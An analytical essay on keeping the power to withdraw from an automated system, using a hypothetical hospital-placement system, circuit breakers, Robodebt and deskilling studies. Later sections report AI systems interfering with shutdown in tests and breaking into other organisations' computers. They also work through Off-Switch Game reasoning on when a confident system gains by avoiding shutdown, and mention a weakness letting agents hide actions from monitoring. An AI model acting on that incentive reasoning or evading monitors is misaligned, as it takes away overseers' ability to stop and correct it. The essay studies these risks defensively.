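During the COVID-19 panic of March 2020, the American market fell 7%, enough to halt trading, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the market never reached the 13% threshold. In China, trading closed early on 4 January 2016, the first day of the new rule. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, which paused trading, and it reached the 7% threshold almost as soon as trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

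China's experience is the usual example of the "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt speeds up selling. An investor who would otherwise wait until tomorrow may sell now if she expects the market to close in ten minutes. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor the same reason to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a breaker can make prices more volatile and therefore more likely to reach its threshold.

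The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, where prices could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one was weak. In Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect, though its members had designed and used the mechanism.

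Whether a threshold draws prices toward it is hard to measure, because the bad news that brings prices near it would also make them fall without it, so China's two closures alone cannot settle the question. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 closed 12% down, close to the second American threshold, but did not reach it. This suggests that the danger depends on the design. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points kept investors from selling for the rest of the day, whereas American investors faced only another short pause after a further fall of six points.

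Jurisdictions also differ in how closely they coordinate trading halts. The United States halts all its share markets together. EU trading venues set their own thresholds for halting trading in individual shares, although a 2024 revision of EU law instructed the European markets regulator to draft common principles for these thresholds.

The hospital system could have its own magnet effect. Suppose the region announced that placements would stop when only 20 free beds remained. As the number approached 20, hospitals expecting a stop might hold back beds for their own patients and so trigger it. The region could reduce this risk by making the first pause short and guaranteeing that the most urgent patients would still get beds during it.

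### What a stop rule must settle beforehand

Even a party that can revoke the system's authority under the seven items of a revocability specification needs a plan for stopping together with the other parties. They must agree on it beforehand because they can't negotiate one during an emergency. In the mid-air collision at Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the conflicting instructions and the impact.

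The plan needs a rule of priority so that crews know which of two conflicting instructions to follow. In normal operation, the duty officer should change a placement through the system, which can then adjust the other crews' instructions. If she has suspended the system, crews should follow her telephone instructions and ignore any new placement from the software. The region also has to decide whose orders prevail if the duty officer and a hospital give different ones during the changeover.

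Priority is of little use to people who don't know that the situation has changed. Another ACAS II Bulletin notes that controllers may not learn of an advisory until a crew reports it, so BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. Notice of a suspension should likewise reach every crew and ward automatically. A crew that has lost contact also needs a default action, such as continuing to its last confirmed hospital.

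The order of shutdown should keep senders and receivers in agreement:

1. The system stops making new placements but keeps its list of beds and journeys.
2. The duty officer gives every hospital the same copy of that list.
3. Hospitals begin placing new patients by telephone, while crews already on the road finish their journeys unless a doctor redirects them.
4. Engineers switch off or replace the software once no journey depends on it.

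If engineers switched the software off first, hospitals might promise the same bed to different crews. Reinstalling last month's version could be just as risky if the hospitals' own software had changed since then.

Stopping the system should lead to a safe state, in which the parties can remain without creating new danger for one another. For a trading firm, this may mean disconnecting from the market with no orders waiting, even though it still holds shares it must sell. A stock exchange can close for fifteen minutes. When a system that coordinates hospitals stops, patients already in ambulances still need care, so its safe state has to include a hospital that expects each of them.

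## Whether withdrawal remains possible after long reliance

The region could write a good shutdown plan when it adopts the hospital system and find ten years later that nobody can carry it out. The board would still have the formal power to revoke, since it could pass a resolution and engineers could switch the software off. But that power is usable only if the region can then keep placing patients without unacceptable harm or expense. The region can lose that ability without any change to the contract, because its staff may forget how to do the work, its alternatives may disappear, its managers may have too much to lose by stopping, or the delegate may have reasons to resist.

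### Skills that nobody practises

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how people who watch over automated industrial plants can lose the skill to run them by hand. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

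An operator who takes over from an automated system needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A hospital duty officer who takes over from a failed system has no such time, and would have to work out which wards are filling up while patients are already waiting.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill through using AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that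 can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the software may not have caused the fall. If doctors tended to use it on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

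A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
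| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies measured different things.

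Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A hospital may be able to wait for its doctors to recover, but the region would need its duty officers to place patients on the first night after withdrawal.

The region's problem could also be worse than either study suggests. The doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, but duty officers might not place a patient by telephone for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. An officer hired in the system's eighth year would never have learned to place patients by telephone.

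### Alternatives that disappear

Skilled people are of little use if the region no longer employs them. If it dismisses the staff who used to phone hospitals, it saves money every year, and for a while it could hire them back. Later, most of them will have retired or found other work, their lists of ward contacts will be out of date, and only the software firm will be able to read the records of recent placements. Engineers could still stop the system within five minutes, but the region might need eighteen months to prepare to work without it.

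Depending on one supplier harms a region even if it never leaves. If rebuilding the telephone service or moving to another firm would cost £6 million, the current firm can raise its total price by almost that much before leaving becomes cheaper. It can also refuse to fix a fault that the region cannot fix itself.

David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the system's first month, the region could go back to the telephone in an afternoon, but it would not yet know that the system handles rare diseases badly. Collingridge did not expect prediction to improve enough to solve this, so he recommended choosing technologies that people can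 correct cheaply once they discover a mistake.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. People can foresee some harms. The Arkansas officials, for example, could have discovered much of what was wrong with their algorithm before using it. Societies can also change technologies they depend on heavily. Countries removed lead from petrol after decades of use, partly because refiners could make petrol without it. Whether an alternative still exists may therefore matter more than how long people have relied on the technology.

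*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, ending in an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden advance. Part of the reasoning is that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have less reason to serve them as AI takes over these roles. On a small scale, staff who place patients by telephone can refuse to carry out a dangerous policy, but the board no longer needs their cooperation once the system does their work.

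*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or a scandal leads voters to intervene, the loss of influence may stop partway. Another objection is that people can control something they depend on. For example, a city cannot do without its water pumps, but the council can replace the company that runs them.

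Defenders of the argument could reply that the council needs people who understand pumps and another company willing to take over, and that both can disappear gradually. Kulveit and colleagues also don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, and they call for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it. Their argument seems strongest when it explains how one institution after another could lose the practical ability to withdraw. It is much less certain that these losses would together cause a catastrophe, or that nobody could reverse them.

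### Robodebt and the interest in carrying on

An institution can keep its skills and alternatives and still fail to stop using a system. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on "income averaging", which spreads annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seems to have claimed while working.

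The Royal Commission into the scheme later called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. Several parties had reason to doubt that the scheme was lawful or had the power to intervene.

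| Party | What it knew or did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| DSS | Received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the law | Pass the advice on and insist on changes |
| DHS | Heard from DSS that the plan needed new legislation, and from one of its own lawyers in 2017 that he was concerned | Stop using averaging, as it eventually did |
| Minister for Social Services | Put the scheme forward as a budget measure in 2015 | Ask Parliament for a new law, or drop the plan |
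| Ombudsman and Information Commissioner | Drew severe criticism from the Commission for how their offices had acted | Investigate and make the problem public |
| Federal Court | Had no case about the scheme before 2019 | Rule on whether it was lawful |

LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the DHS minute that first set out the plan in June 2014 did not identify the law as an obstacle. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that DSS did not pass on its legal advice. But the Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, knew DSS had told DHS that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that followed reversed DSS's position without explanation. Morrison has rejected the Commission's findings against him.

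Later warnings also had little effect. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a former senior DHS lawyer, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether averaging was lawful, the DSS legal team sought advice to justify it. Some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also ruled against debts based on averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the scheme kept producing new debts.

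Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's report by the Australian regulator APRA. But the government kept basing debts on averaging alone until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. By then, welfare recipient Deanna Amato was challenging her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and her case was the first to establish that the scheme was unlawful. In a settlement a year after the announcement, the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and add A$112 million in compensation, for about 400,000 people.

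The institution's interests probably explain much of the delay. Ministers had budgeted for the savings, so stopping would have left a gap. It would also have suggested that the debts already collected were unlawful. Each month of operation added to the money the government would have to return if it admitted the mistake. The department could have stopped using averaging as soon as it decided to, since there was no technical obstacle.

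In its response to the Robodebt inquiry's report, the Australian Government acknowledged the finding that institutional checks should have ended the scheme long before the court ruled. This is a reason for the region to give the power to suspend the system to someone whose budget doesn't depend on it, and to require staff to send that person any legal advice about it. The region should not rely on an inquiry to uncover such advice afterwards. The Robodebt inquiry needed 115 witnesses, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

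### When a delegate has a reason to accept being stopped

A delegate could also make revocation harder. In tests, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a system would have a reason not to interfere.

Suppose the hospital system is considering sending every hip patient to one specialist ward. It gives a 60% probability that this would benefit the region, which is worth +10, and a 40% probability that it would do harm, which is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. The system moves first and has three options:

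1. It can act without letting anyone stop it. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, meaning that it proposes the plan and lets the duty officer either allow it or switch the system off. If she always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one does not, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the officer knows something the system doesn't, namely whether the plan is good. But if she judges wrongly with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good plan or allows a bad one:

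0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The threshold falls as the system becomes more confident. If the system gives the plan a probability p of being good, with p at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect officer | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
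|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Most duty officers are wrong at least 1% of the time, so a very confident system would have little reason to defer to them. Writers on AI alignment describe a related worry, the problem of "fully updated deference", in which a system that has learned all it can about what people want has nothing more to gain from letting them stop it. Little is lost if the system's confidence is justified, but otherwise the off switch fails when people need it.

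The model also assumes that the officer understands the plan, that asking her takes no time, and that being off is harmless. Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and argues that the original paper's mathematical assumptions are usually unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the system see different things. Even a system that helps a perfectly rational person may then sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown. For example, the hospital system might have a patient's test results that the officer's screen doesn't show.

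A more serious objection is that the system and the region may not have the same interests. Suppose the software firm earns 1 whenever the system runs and nothing when it is off, whatever happens to patients. For the firm, acting is worth 1 and deferring to a perfect officer is worth only 0.6, because she would switch the system off 40% of the time. If the firm's fee doesn't depend on how patients fare, uncertainty about what is good for them gives it no reason to defer. The region could change this by paying the firm during a suspension, or by making the fee depend on results.

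Even a system designed to serve the region could contain an error in its model of what the region wants. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that this kind of error can remove a system's incentive to follow a shutdown command. He suggested designing systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works. This is good advice for the region because its engineers can test a component that cuts off the system's access to the hospitals far more easily than they can check everything the system has learned.

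### Developers that paused their own systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, in several cases after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Two terms help to explain what they stopped: pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and reinforcement learning, which then trains the model by rewarding success at tasks.

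| Pause | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | The largest run on 28 August, while some small ones stayed on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Training on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning | The tests and most of the training by 31 August |
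| Anthropic, autumn | The start of pretraining for its next model, and the general release of new advanced models | Pretraining due in January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model. Anthropic had formally committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic could therefore also decide whether to keep a promise to stop.

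*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted that makes stopping the default. The company's most serious security alerts go to several teams at once, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under Robodebt, by contrast, officials let the scheme continue while they had doubts about it.

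Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, says that by Anthropic's own account, the company's earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

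Anthropic's autumn delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. But the commentary accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic reported it in its IPO filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Publishing the planned start date in advance and letting an outside evaluator confirm it would have taken Anthropic little effort and made the delay much easier to believe.

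These pauses are some evidence against the assumption of uninterrupted progress, because companies in a race gave up weeks of work. But they are weak evidence about withdrawal after long reliance, because customers kept the models they already used. The companies stopped training, testing and new releases, and nobody depends on an unfinished model the way patients would depend on the hospital system.

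### Drills, periods without the system and authority that lapses

The region can test its usable power before having to rely on it. In a drill, the duty officers would receive an unannounced order to place imaginary patients by telephone. An observer would record how long they took to start and how many patients they sent to a suitable ward. The region should run the same drill before it adopts the system, because it can't measure a loss of skill without knowing how good its staff were beforehand.

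Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Drills should sometimes surprise the officers with a wrong telephone number or a ward that has closed without notice.

Working without the system is a more demanding test. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control a plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. If the region placed real patients by telephone for one hour a week, at one patient a minute, and each journey took five minutes longer on average, patients would travel an extra 300 minutes a week in total. Choosing a quiet hour would reduce the extra travel, but staff would then practise only the easy cases. The region could begin with quiet hours and patients who are not in danger, and add busier periods as the officers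 improve.

Neither test helps if managers ignore the results. The board could therefore make the system's authority lapse after, say, three years unless the board votes to renew it. Someone would then have to justify continuing the system, whereas Robodebt continued by default. If Robodebt had needed renewal in 2017, a minister would have had to state publicly that averaging was lawful.

Renewal can become a formality. The US Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 before letting them lapse in 2020. A vote also gives the board no real choice if the region can't manage without the system, because the board would have to accept whatever terms the firm offered. If rebuilding the telephone service takes eighteen months, the vote has to come at least that long before the authority ends, and the supply contract should end when the authority does.

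The board should also require the officers to work without the system for a period shortly before each vote, and have someone outside the region's management judge the results. If the officers do badly, letting the authority lapse at once would endanger patients. The board could then renew it for only as long as the officers need to relearn the work, and set aside money to train them.
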